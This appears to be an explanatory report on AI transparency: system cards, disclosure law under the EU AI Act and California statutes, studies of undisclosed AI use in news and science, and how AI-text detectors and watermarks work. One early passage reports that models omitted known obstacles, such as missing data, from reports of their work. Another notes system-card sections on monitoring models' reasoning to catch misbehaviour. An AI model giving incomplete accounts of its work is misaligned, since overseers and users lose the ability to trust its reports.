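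A description of how a model fails often helps a reviewer more than a percentage. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's November card, quotes a passage about "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research with only shallow relevance to the problem. The finding comes from a biology exercise, but a nurse can apply it directly. If a draft cites a study, she should check whether the study looked at patients like hers.

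According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the two models in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Suppose a newsroom asks one of them to tabulate ten years of council votes, and the minutes for 2019 won't open. The table may have a gap, or a total that omits 2019 without a note. An editor who knows about this weakness will check that all ten years are included before she checks the numbers.

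### How much do companies disclose?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly from Stanford University, scores each AI company out of 100 on what it discloses about its flagship foundation model, including training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other products depend. For the latest edition, from December 2025, seven companies submitted reports on their own models and the index team wrote reports for the other six, including Anthropic, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

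The 13 companies averaged 40. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15. According to AIgazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops*, IBM scored highest, at 95, and was the only company to give outside researchers enough detail to recreate its training data.

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues assessed the transparency of ten developers in October 2023 and found an average score of 37. The average rose to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Xiong, Liang and Bommasani (2025) conclude in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the earlier progress has deteriorated. But part of the fall may come from changes in the measurement, because the team revised its indicators for the first time in 2025 and added companies it had never scored before, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

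Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, which can't be explained by the addition of new companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* counts this drop as a real loss of transparency. High scores were still possible under the new indicators, since IBM and Writer, which both sell to businesses, improved a great deal. The industry as a whole probably became less open, but by less than 18 points.

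A company's total score is only a rough guide for a deployer, because it adds up disclosures that matter to different people. One indicator in the first edition asked whether a developer disclosed the wages of the people who label its data, which matters to a labour inspector but doesn't help a nurse reviewing a draft. Xiong and her co-authors found companies most secretive about training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use the models after release. Information about use would help the clinic most, since it would show whether other clinics already use the model for the same job.

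The index is also a year old, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced models it scored, such as o3 and Claude 4. It covers flagship models, so it doesn't assess the documentation for the thousands of products that other companies build on them.

### What the law now requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. They must write technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. They must also publish a summary of their training content and give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. Free, open-source models are exempt from much of this unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine these providers in August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models that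 were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The company that built a drafting tool has a direct claim to information about the model's limits, but a clinic that buys the finished tool does not and would have to ask for that information in the contract.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release or substantially change such a model. The report must include the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and publish a framework for managing that risk. A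 system card can serve as the report. In its September card, Anthropic lists SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models among the regimes its compliance framework covers.

That card shows the influence of such lists. Its introduction states that the model is multilingual and produces only text, links to the policy on permitted uses and explains how to contact the company. All of this takes little effort to disclose. The risk assessment takes much more work, and it concerns catastrophes, which SB 53 defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. A model that regularly gets one medicine's dose wrong would be a serious problem for the clinic but would fall well below that threshold.

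Another Californian law, AB 2013, requires documentation of the data used to train generative AI. According to Smith and Luka, the remaining gap is that these laws rarely require organisations that deploy a model to document their own systems in any standard form. The records that would have traced the clinic's missing warnings to a word limit are therefore mostly voluntary.

### Does anyone read it?

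Critics of system cards complain, with some justification, that companies write them for regulators and rivals. Mowshowitz, who reviews each major card, says that much of the content has to be there "in case something goes wrong" and that he tries to skip it. The Fable 5.1 card has about 40 pages of capability results, which help show that the model beats its competitors. OpenAI devotes about 28 pages of the GPT-6 Astra card to whether people can catch misbehaviour by monitoring the model's reasoning, and about one to hallucinations. This is defensible if the worst outcome is a model that evades control, but a hallucination is much more likely to harm the clinic.

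The length of system cards is another problem. A clinic manager reading at two minutes a page would need seven hours to finish the Fable 5.1 card, and Anthropic released the next version about ten weeks later. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists eight recent cards and updates, several of which amend earlier cards. Even *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of what it calls "another giant system card", glosses over the parts that haven't changed much.

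The cards should keep their detail, because specialists need it to find mistakes in the testing. Smith and Luka compare documentation for a system to that for a building, where occupants need exit signs, operators need blueprints and inspectors need compliance reports. Providers already write detailed technical documents, but the clinic lacks a short guide to medical use, perhaps two pages, with the known types of error, the languages tested and the date of the last change.

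Trade secrecy justifies withholding some information more than other information. A rival could gain from a detailed recipe for training data, and a description of a model's safeguards could help someone get around them. Smith and Luka also mention less respectable motives, such as avoiding liability for copyrighted training material and protecting a product's image. None of these reasons justifies hiding that a model handles children's doses badly, since a rival can learn that by asking the model a few hundred questions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* finds that companies that sell to other businesses are considerably more open than the rest. These companies also have trade secrets, but their customers' purchasing departments can refuse to buy a system that lacks documentation.

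That pressure works only if customers ask, and the evidence on whether they do is discouraging. Smith and Luka's team surveyed 400 end users, developers and policymakers in 2026, and only 32% of the end users had ever opened a model card. Respondents most wanted transparency about accuracy, which 73% chose, but end users preferred to get it from citations and signs of confidence next to the answer. The 32% figure could be less alarming than it looks, because end users aren't the same as deployers. If one person at the clinic reads the card and shows the nurses its warnings, the nurses don't need to read it themselves.

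*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, seven of them at software companies and all in organisations that already relied on AI for core work. Ten described having to take other companies' compliance on "blind faith", and 13 described a rush to adopt AI without proper attention to risk. Two spoke of financial pressure on auditors to approve what they audit. The interviews don't show whether better documents would have changed anyone's behaviour, and people with no time to consider risk may not have time to read even a two-page summary. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts, so the numbers don't represent the industry.

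Some evidence suggests that information helps when it appears where people work. The doctors whose diagnoses improved when a traffic light accompanied ChatGPT's advice also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, which is the kind of figure a model card contains. However, the traffic light may explain most of the improvement.

The clinic could test its documentation with planted errors. It would give half the nurses a short warning about the painkiller and kidney disease, plant 20 drafts with that mistake in each group's queue, and compare how many each group caught. With so few drafts, only a large difference, such as 8 caught without the warning and 16 with it, would be strong evidence that the warning helped.

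## Is the use of AI disclosed, and what does disclosure do?

System cards and review logs are for people who work with a model. Patients and newspaper readers see neither, and usually learn that AI was involved only if someone tells them.

What there is to disclose depends on the situation. A patient who types a question into a clinic's website may need to know that she is talking to an AI, and someone who watches a video of the clinic's director may need to know that AI generated it. When a doctor at the clinic submits a paper to a journal, the editors may want to know that she used AI, perhaps to polish her English or to write code for her statistics. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers the chat and the video. Rules about authors' use of AI come mainly from journals, newspapers and contracts, and they give authors much more discretion over what to disclose.

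### Who must tell whom under Article 50

| Situation | Who must act | Who is meant to find out | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person talks to an AI system | The provider | That person | A notice, at the latest when the first interaction starts |
| A system generates or alters images, sound, video or text | The provider | Anyone with software that can check | A machine-readable mark in the output |
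| A system reads people's emotions or sorts them by biometric traits | The deployer | The people exposed to it | A notice, at the latest on first exposure |
| An organisation makes a deepfake | The deployer | The audience | A label people can see or hear, at the latest on first exposure |
| An organisation publishes AI text on a matter of public interest, without human review or editorial control | The deployer | Readers | A visible label, at the latest on first exposure |

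Providers can leave out the chatbot notice if a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission reads this exception narrowly. A coding assistant available only to professional programmers needs no notice, but a helpdesk chatbot does, because people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one. An AI agent that writes to strangers or books appointments has to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for.

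If the clinic's patients chat with the system directly, they must get a notice at the start, and the Commission thinks health advice will probably require reminders too. If a nurse properly reviews an AI draft and sends it herself, Article 50 does not require anyone to tell the patient, because the patient is dealing with the nurse and a private message is not a publication. If the clinic uses Claude, Anthropic's usage policy still requires it to disclose the use of AI in a tailored recommendation, but that duty comes from a contract the patient has never seen.

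The rules for deployers don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Someone who makes a deepfake of a politician as a hobby and posts it on social media has no duty under the Act to label it, though the company behind the image generator must still mark the file. A platform that only carries the post isn't a deployer either. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but the Act doesn't require it. Much of what people see online is therefore outside the labelling duty.

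### Why the small print doesn't count

Article 50(5) requires the information to be clear and distinguishable, and to be given no later than the first interaction or exposure. A sentence in the terms of service meets none of these requirements, because few people read the terms, the sentence looks like the text around it, and a patient can finish a whole conversation without opening the page. The European Commission accepts such a sentence in addition to a proper notice but not in place of one.

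Some notices are more visible but still unclear. "Services on this website use AI" doesn't tell a patient whether she is talking to one of those services. Calling a chatbot an "assistant" is ambiguous, since clinics also employ human assistants, and "this system uses LLMs" means nothing to someone who doesn't know the abbreviation. A line above the chat box reading "You are interacting with an AI system" would be enough.

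For deepfakes and published text, a machine-readable mark can't replace the label. Readers must be able to notice the label without special software.

### Deepfakes, satire and fiction

The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. So if the clinic advertises with a realistic video of an invented patient praising her treatment, it has probably made a deepfake. It doesn't matter whether the clinic meant to mislead anyone.

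An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake, because nobody will take it for real. A photograph from which AI has removed noise or a passer-by is not a deepfake either, as long as the change doesn't affect what viewers would conclude from it. The same edit to a news photograph could make it a deepfake.

Deepfakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional come under a lighter rule, which still requires their makers to disclose them, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A film with a digital replica of a dead actor could presumably carry a notice before it starts instead of a caption over each scene. The word "evidently" narrows the rule considerably. A picture that mocks a minister's policy qualifies if the audience can tell that it is satire, but an imitation of a news report may not. If a work is both creative and informative, the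 ordinary labelling rule applies.

### Dates and fines

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. The extension covered only those marks, so the provider of a chatbot launched in 2024 still had to ensure from August that users were told they were talking to an AI. Content that a deployer generated before 2 August needs no label, except for some text published after that date. For example, a newspaper that had a model write an article in July and published it in September without review had to label it.

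National authorities do most of the enforcement. The maximum fine for most companies is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two, so a local newspaper with a turnover of 2 million euros could pay at most 60,000 euros. The maximum for EU institutions is 750,000 euros.

### Undisclosed AI in American newspapers

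The best evidence on disclosure in the news predates these rules and comes from outside the EU. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a commercial AI-content detector, classified 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and about 4% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found a disclosure of AI use in seven.

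The study relies on a detector, Pangram, to find undisclosed AI use, so the detector's errors affect the results. A false positive makes disclosure look rarer than it is, because a reporter who didn't use AI has nothing to disclose. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces (0.1%) published before ChatGPT. But all of the pieces came from three national newspapers, and the detector could do worse on a small paper's formulaic weather reports. Some of the researchers also work for the company that sells Pangram.

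False positives can't account for the low disclosure rate, even under a harsher test using another detector, GPTZero. It classified differently 21.6% of the articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated. If GPTZero was right every time and the same share of the 200 articles was really human-written, about 43 reporters would have had nothing to disclose, and the disclosure rate would rise from 3.5% to 4.5%.

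It is harder to say how many of the other 193 articles should have carried a disclosure, because the detector can't distinguish paragraphs that AI wrote from paragraphs that AI only tidied up. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, so most of the reporters were probably not breaking any published rule. Readers still had reason to want disclosure. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles classified as AI-generated and found at least one invented or false claim in 41, compared with 5 of 100 classified as human. Any editorial review of those 41 articles had failed to remove the false claims.

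### Science, where there are rules

Many scientific journals require authors to disclose AI use, and some ask every author directly, so researchers can count the answers without an AI detector. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, counted them for the JAMA Network's medical journals, and AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, did so for the BMJ Group's journals. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* and *Lexical Diffusion*, a study of an ophthalmology journal, counted disclosure statements in published articles. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, looked at two computer science conferences, EMNLP and ICLR.

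| Where | Sample | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 13 JAMA Network journals | 82,829 submissions, September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% |
| 49 BMJ Group journals | 25,114 submissions, April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
| Medical education journals | 2,046 published articles | 2.5% |
| One ophthalmology journal | 633 published articles, January 2024 to May 2026 | 4.4% |
| EMNLP 2025 | Accepted papers | 40% |
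| ICLR 2026 | Submitted papers | 64% |

The medical figures are far lower than the 50% to 76% of researchers who say in surveys that they use AI. Part of this gap is expected, because a researcher who used a chatbot once last year may have written a given paper without it. At the JAMA Network journals, the share disclosing AI use rose from 1.6% to 4.2% during the study.

Computer scientists disclose far more often, perhaps because AI is their subject and using it embarrasses them less. But their statements often leave out what other researchers most want to know. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought disclosure mattered most when AI had proposed hypotheses, helped develop theories or generated data, and least for tasks such as suggesting a title. Authors mostly disclosed using AI to polish text or edit code. Those surveyed also expected authors to take responsibility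 for AI-assisted work, but 77% of the ICLR statements and 98% of the EMNLP ones didn't mention responsibility.

The most quoted figure for science is much lower than any of these. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1%, disclosed using AI to help with writing. The share had reached 0.43% by early 2025. They estimated that about 40 papers with signs of AI appeared for each one that disclosed it, and that AI text was spreading equally fast in journals with and without an AI policy.

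Both numbers in that ratio are unreliable. He and Bu probably missed many disclosures, because they looked in the methods and acknowledgements sections, while many journals ask for disclosures just before the references and a few ask for them in a cover letter or submission form. Their estimate of AI use comes from word patterns across large groups of papers, so it can't identify which papers should have disclosed AI use or distinguish polishing from writing. They acknowledge that formulaic technical prose and the English of non-native speakers may produce false positives. The comparison between journals is also weak, because they didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy. A policy adopted in December 2024 could hardly have affected papers published the next month.

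Results from cancer research are easier to interpret, because the journals' own staff could compare detector results with what authors had declared. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale, reports the results of running a detector on submissions to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. The detector flagged 23% of abstracts from 2024. It flagged 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT, so false positives would account for about 20 of the 2,749 flags. In the first half of 2025, it flagged 36% of abstracts, while authors disclosed AI use in 9% of all submissions. Even if every author who disclosed AI use was among those flagged, three-quarters of the flagged authors did not disclose it.

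In late 2023, the same journals banned their peer reviewers from using AI. The share of flagged reviews fell for one quarter and then rose again, reaching 4.8% in 2024. Reviewers who break a ban have a reason not to disclose their AI use.

Detectors also miss some AI-written text. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* tested Pangram on sections of old papers that several models had rewritten. Pangram caught every section from three of the models, but recognised only seven of ten abstracts from a model released shortly before the test as fully AI-written. Estimates of AI use may therefore miss some use of the newest models. The effect on the estimated disclosure rate is less clear, because it depends on whether the authors the detector misses disclose their AI use more or less often than the rest. A detector also can't show that AI chose the statistical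 test if a human wrote every word, although that kind of use is closer to what the computer scientists most wanted to know about.

### Campaigns and social platforms

Like newspapers, political candidates rarely disclose their use of AI. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) classified 6.5% of American candidates' material as AI-generated, but found only one campaign website that directly disclosed using AI.

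Social platforms can label AI-made posts themselves, so disclosure depends less on the honesty of whoever posts. This hasn't worked well so far. In October 2025 the publication Indicator reported that it had put more than 500 AI-made posts on large platforms and that only about 30% were labeled. Indicator had made the posts itself, so it didn't need a detector to know they were AI-made.

Platforms have become more active since then. YouTube has begun to label AI videos automatically, according to *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) relays an account of labels on Instagram and TikTok under the rules that took effect in August. An increase in labels doesn't show what share of AI posts still lack one. Measuring that would require repeating Indicator's test, ideally with posts from organisations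 that the EU rules cover and from private users, whom they don't.

### What readers do with a disclosure

In surveys by the Pew Research Center that Russell and colleagues cite, 76% of Americans said it was important to them to be able to tell whether AI had produced what they were reading. But 56% said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew AI had written it.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found the same penalty in 13 experiments reported in 2025. Participants judged people such as a professor who had used AI for grading, and they trusted those who admitted using AI less than those who said nothing. The effect persisted when the admission was reworded or made compulsory, and it was weaker but still present among participants who liked technology. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* describes an experiment in which voters rated candidates as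 less authentic and less trustworthy after seeing that their campaign material came from AI.

By contrast, a study of scientific abstracts that Mohapatra and Pruthi discuss found that disclosure increased trust. Readers who saw no disclosure speculated about where the text had come from, and disclosure settled the question. Readers gave the highest marks for clarity to abstracts described as written by a human and edited by AI, and the lowest for quality and trust to those described as entirely AI-written. The two sets of results are compatible if disclosure reduces trust when readers would otherwise have assumed that a person did the work, but reduces it only slightly, or even increases it, when they already suspect AI. The loss of trust may therefore shrink as suspicion spreads.

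People can trust an author less and still believe the message just as much. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, with different authorship labels. More than nine in ten believed the label they saw, but the arguments persuaded those who saw an AI label about as much as they persuaded everyone else. An AI label on a persuasive but misleading article about vaccines may therefore damage the publisher's reputation and leave readers just as misled. Readers who want to avoid AI-written news can still use labels to do so.

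The form of a disclosure also affects what people conclude from it. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) compared several ways of showing how a journalist and an AI had shared the work on an article. Plain text conveyed this worst. Timelines of the editorial steps were clearer, but a timeline organised by who did what made AI's part seem larger in articles that were mostly human work, which could be unfair to a journalist who used AI only to check spelling.

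### Why silence pays

An author who knows that disclosing AI use reduces trust has a reason to keep quiet. Schilke and Reimann found that people are trusted even less if someone else exposes their AI use than if they admit it, but whether this encourages honesty depends on the chance of exposure. If exposure lost an author three times as much trust as an admission, silence would still lose less trust on average when the chance of exposure was below one in three. For most newspaper reporters and scientists, the chance has surely been much lower than that.

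Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that journals rarely say how they treat a disclosure. Scientists may fear that a polished manuscript will score lower if they disclose that AI polished it, and that editors will wonder why they didn't use AI if the English is clumsy. At the cancer journals, editors rejected manuscripts with flagged text before peer review considerably more often. These rejections were associated with AI text that the detector had found, whether or not the author had disclosed it, and weaker papers may contain more of it. The Scholarly Kitchen's *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years* (2025) therefore goes beyond the evidence when it takes the rejections as bias against authors who disclose AI use, though authors who are already worried may well read them the same way.

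Some failures to disclose AI use are more innocent. Journals often require disclosure when AI helps to "revise" a text but not when it checks grammar, and a chatbot asked to fix the grammar may rewrite half the sentences. In a survey of 777 researchers, also described by Mohapatra and Pruthi, the reasons for not disclosing included that researchers had decided for themselves that the use was appropriate, or that they regarded AI as normal. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, is unsympathetic to such reasons. He compares hidden AI use to a hidden conflict of interest and told Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, "I would describe it as a lie." He also wants publishers to drop vague exemptions such as "light editing", which would leave authors fewer excuses.

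Stricter rules alone would not remove the incentive to hide AI use as long as authors are penalized for disclosing it and can avoid the penalty by saying nothing. If nearly everyone disclosed, disclosure would no longer make anyone stand out, so the penalty should shrink. The experiments can't show whether it would, because they compare people who disclose with people who say nothing. Journals could help by promising not to count a disclosure against a manuscript and by checking a random sample of papers that don't have one.

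### Too many labels?

Google and Meta both signed the EU's code of practice on marking and labelling in July 2026, and both complained about it. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, warned that people will find it harder to get the context they need if overlapping labels and legal disclosures flood the internet. Reinisch, in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, wrote of a "growing array" of labels that could overwhelm people. The worry is reasonable, even though it comes from companies that the rules cost money. Most people click through cookie notices without reading them, and they will soon ignore a label that appears on every holiday photo with an AI-adjusted sky.

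Other critics add that labeling some content makes the rest seem more credible than it is. Neither company made this argument when it signed. The argument draws on research about a different kind of label, the fact-checker's warning. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried these warnings, people were more inclined to believe false headlines without them.

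To illustrate how this could work with AI using the figures from the cancer journals, suppose that 36 out of 100 submissions contain AI text and nine of those disclose it. Of the 91 that don't disclose any, 27 contain AI text, so an editor who takes silence to mean "no AI" will be wrong about 30% of them. If 32 of the 36 disclosed it, she would be wrong about only four in 68, or 6%. False credibility is therefore mostly a problem of patchy disclosure. Wider compliance would reduce it but not eliminate it, and the few who still hid their AI use would benefit from others disclosing theirs.

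Concern about overload is a reason to use fewer kinds of label. The European Commission takes some account of this in its guidelines, where it warns of "banner blindness", says that one prominent notice will usually be enough for a chatbot, and recommends standard icons. Colour correction doesn't turn a photo into a deepfake, and text that an editor has properly reviewed needs no label. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose something similar for science, with disclosure mandatory for some research tasks, recommended for others and optional for the rest. Both approaches aim to reserve labels for content that people would judge differently if they knew where it came from. For example, viewers need to know if a politician never gave the speech shown in a video, but they don't need to know if software removed the hum from a recording of a real speech.

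Narrower rules would make labels easier to notice and defend. But a person who fakes a speech to swing an election will not label it, whatever the rules require. Other people need a mark that the faker failed to remove, or a detector that works without one, to identify the speech as fake.

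## How do AI-content detectors work, and how often are they wrong?

The three kinds of AI-content detectors are forensic detectors, watermark detectors, and metadata checkers, which read a signed note attached to a file. A positive result means something different for each.

### Judging a text by its wording

The simplest forensic method measures how predictable the wording is. The detector runs the text through a language model, which assigns each word a probability based on the words before it. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes a version that averages the logarithms of these probabilities and treats a high average as a sign of AI writing. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their writing is more predictable to another model than most human writing is.

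Suppose the model assigns four successive words the probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5. The usual measure of predictability, perplexity, is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/4), or about 1.9, roughly what it would be if each word were one of two equally likely options. Less predictable words, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.05, would have a perplexity of about 9. Some detectors also measure "burstiness", which is how much predictability varies over the text.

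Human writing can be predictable too. A weather report is predictable, and so is a famous speech that appears many times in the model's training data. An essay by someone with a small English vocabulary may also be predictable.

Most commercial detectors now rely on trained classifiers. Developers show a neural network many examples of human and AI writing until it can tell them apart. Pangram's developers pair human texts with closely matching AI texts so that the network can't just learn that AI writes about certain subjects. They also look for human texts that are hard for the network to classify and train it further on those. According to the research group Epoch AI, the company says this pushes false positives towards zero. Outsiders can't always tell how a product works. Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness, while *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing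 Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* calls it a deep neural classifier.

A classifier can go out of date. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested an open-source classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Given one human and one AI news article, it identified the AI article less than half the time, whichever of four newer models had written it. According to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of the same research, open-source detection misclassified up to 78% of human text.

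### How a watermark gets into text

A watermark detector doesn't have to rely on writing style. The best-documented method for text is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since then, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes Claude's watermark as a version of the same approach.

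Anthropic uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 60% and "overcast" 40%. Normally a random number would settle the choice. In a simplified version of SynthID-Text, this happens instead:

1. The software draws two candidates at random, in proportion to their probabilities. It may draw the same word twice.
2. It combines a secret key, the few preceding words and each candidate to calculate a score of 0 or 1 for that candidate. The scores look random to anyone without the key, but the same inputs always give the same score.
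3. The candidate with the higher score goes into the text. If the scores are equal, chance decides.

The real method repeats the contest over many rounds, like a knockout tournament. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, describes the same process for Claude, in which the key and recent words determine a seed, the seed determines scores, and the choice favours high scores.

This doesn't make the model more likely to choose "grey" overall. The software draws "grey" twice 36% of the time, "overcast" twice 16% of the time and one of each 48% of the time. In a mixed pair, each word is equally likely to have the better score, so "grey" is chosen half the time. Its total is 36% + 24% = 60%, the same as before. Readers don't seem to notice a difference either. Anthropic reports that Google DeepMind gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no statistically significant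 change in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Testing for the key

The key holder tests a text by recalculating each word's score from the key and the words before it, without needing the user's original question. In human writing, about half of the scores should be 1. The share is higher in watermarked text because whenever the two candidates differed, the winner had a 75% chance of scoring 1. With the probabilities above, the expected share is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.48, or 62%.

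In a text with 200 such choices, about 124 would score 1, compared with 100 in human writing. Human writing would reach 124 by chance only about once in 2,000 texts. With 20 choices, about 12 would score 1, which is useless as evidence because human writing scores at least that many about a quarter of the time.

Factual text has the same problem at any length. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", a good model might give "Mathematica" a probability of 98%. The expected share of 1s is then only 51%, hardly different from human writing. Generated code carries little trace for the same reason, except in comments and other places where the wording can vary.

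Editing weakens the pattern quickly because each score depends on several words. If a word's score also depends on the four words before it, changing one word disrupts its own score and the next four. After random changes to a quarter of the words, about 24% of the scores (0.75^5) would remain intact.

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's watermark detector catches about 80% of passages of 200 tokens (the words and pieces of words that models work with), but only 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. The 80% figure assumes a target of 1% false positives, so even a watermark test can wrongly flag text by someone who never used the model.

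### What a Claude watermark shows

A positive test means that Claude probably chose many of the words, but not necessarily that it was the author. If a Polish researcher writes a paper and has Claude translate it into English, Claude chooses every English word, and the whole translation carries the watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers could put an AI signature on their own press releases by having Claude clean up, translate or format them.

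Light proofreading is less likely to leave a detectable watermark. When Claude repeats a person's sentence with one comma moved, it chooses almost none of the words, so only its few corrections can carry the watermark. Anthropic says that these may be too few to detect, and that the test can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. The watermark also doesn't identify the user.

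A negative watermark test does not show whether AI was involved. The text may come from ChatGPT, whose watermark would need a different key, or from an older Claude model before Anthropic added marking. It may be too short, or somebody may have rewritten it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also says that output from six older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer has changed the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

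People can also forge watermarks. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* cites ETH Zurich work, presented in 2024, in which researchers succeeded more than 80% of the time in putting imitation watermarks on human writing. The work predates Claude's watermark, so the figure may not apply to it, but it is still a good reason not to treat any text watermark as proof against someone.

### Signed metadata

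Images and documents can carry more explicit evidence. Under C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing software also use, the program that makes a file attaches a note about where it came from. The process works roughly like this:

1. The program calculates a digital fingerprint of the content, which would change if anyone altered the file.
2. It puts the fingerprint in the note, with a statement such as "made or processed with Claude".
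3. It signs the note with a private key that only the provider holds.
4. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the note and whether the content still fits the fingerprint.

A valid signature is therefore much stronger evidence than a style score, and outsiders can check it without learning any secret. But taking a screenshot, converting the file or saving it again can remove the signed note, often unintentionally, and text pasted into an email never had one. A watermark in an image's pixels can survive some of these changes, so providers often use both.

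| Evidence | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic flag | The content resembles AI output that the developers trained the detector to recognise | AI may have made it in a style the detector doesn't recognise |
| Claude watermark | Claude probably chose many of the words, as writer, translator or editor | Another model, a short passage, later rewriting |
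| Signed metadata | The named provider's software handled the file, and the signed content hasn't changed since | Someone may have lost or removed the note |

None of the three shows whether the content is true. Even a photograph with a camera maker's valid signature can have a false caption.

### The detectors of 2023

Forensic detectors earned their bad reputation early. In January 2023, OpenAI released a classifier that needed at least 1,000 characters of text. It caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, according to Digital Trends, and OpenAI withdrew it the same year. If a tenth of the texts it checked were AI-written, about three in four of its flags would have been wrong.

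That year Weixin Liang and colleagues also tested detectors on essays by non-native English writers. The detectors classified more than half of these essays as AI-generated, as Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* recounts. One would expect this from software that measures predictability, since people writing in a second language often stick to common words. Neither result can be taken as the error rate of a detector sold today, but good results on professional English prose don't prove that newer products have solved the problem for non-native writers.

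### Tests from 2025 and 2026

To test detectors, Jabarian and Imas assembled 1,992 human texts from before 2020 and had four language models write a counterpart to each. Epoch AI used 495 passages by 99 published authors, all from before 2022. Two other studies checked detectors before using them. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used one to find AI-written pages among the sources that AI search engines cite, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used one to measure AI text across the web. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on the abstracts of research papers.

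| Test | Human texts | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, 2025 | 1,992 reviews, blogs, news articles, novel excerpts and CVs | Pangram: almost none | Pangram: almost none |
| *Synthetic Sources?*, May 2026 | 200 from a public test collection | Pangram and GPTZero: none | Pangram and GPTZero: none |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | 495 passages from blogs, fiction and science | Pangram and GPTZero: none; Originality.ai: 4% | Plain prompts: 0–1%; imitating an author: 10–18% |
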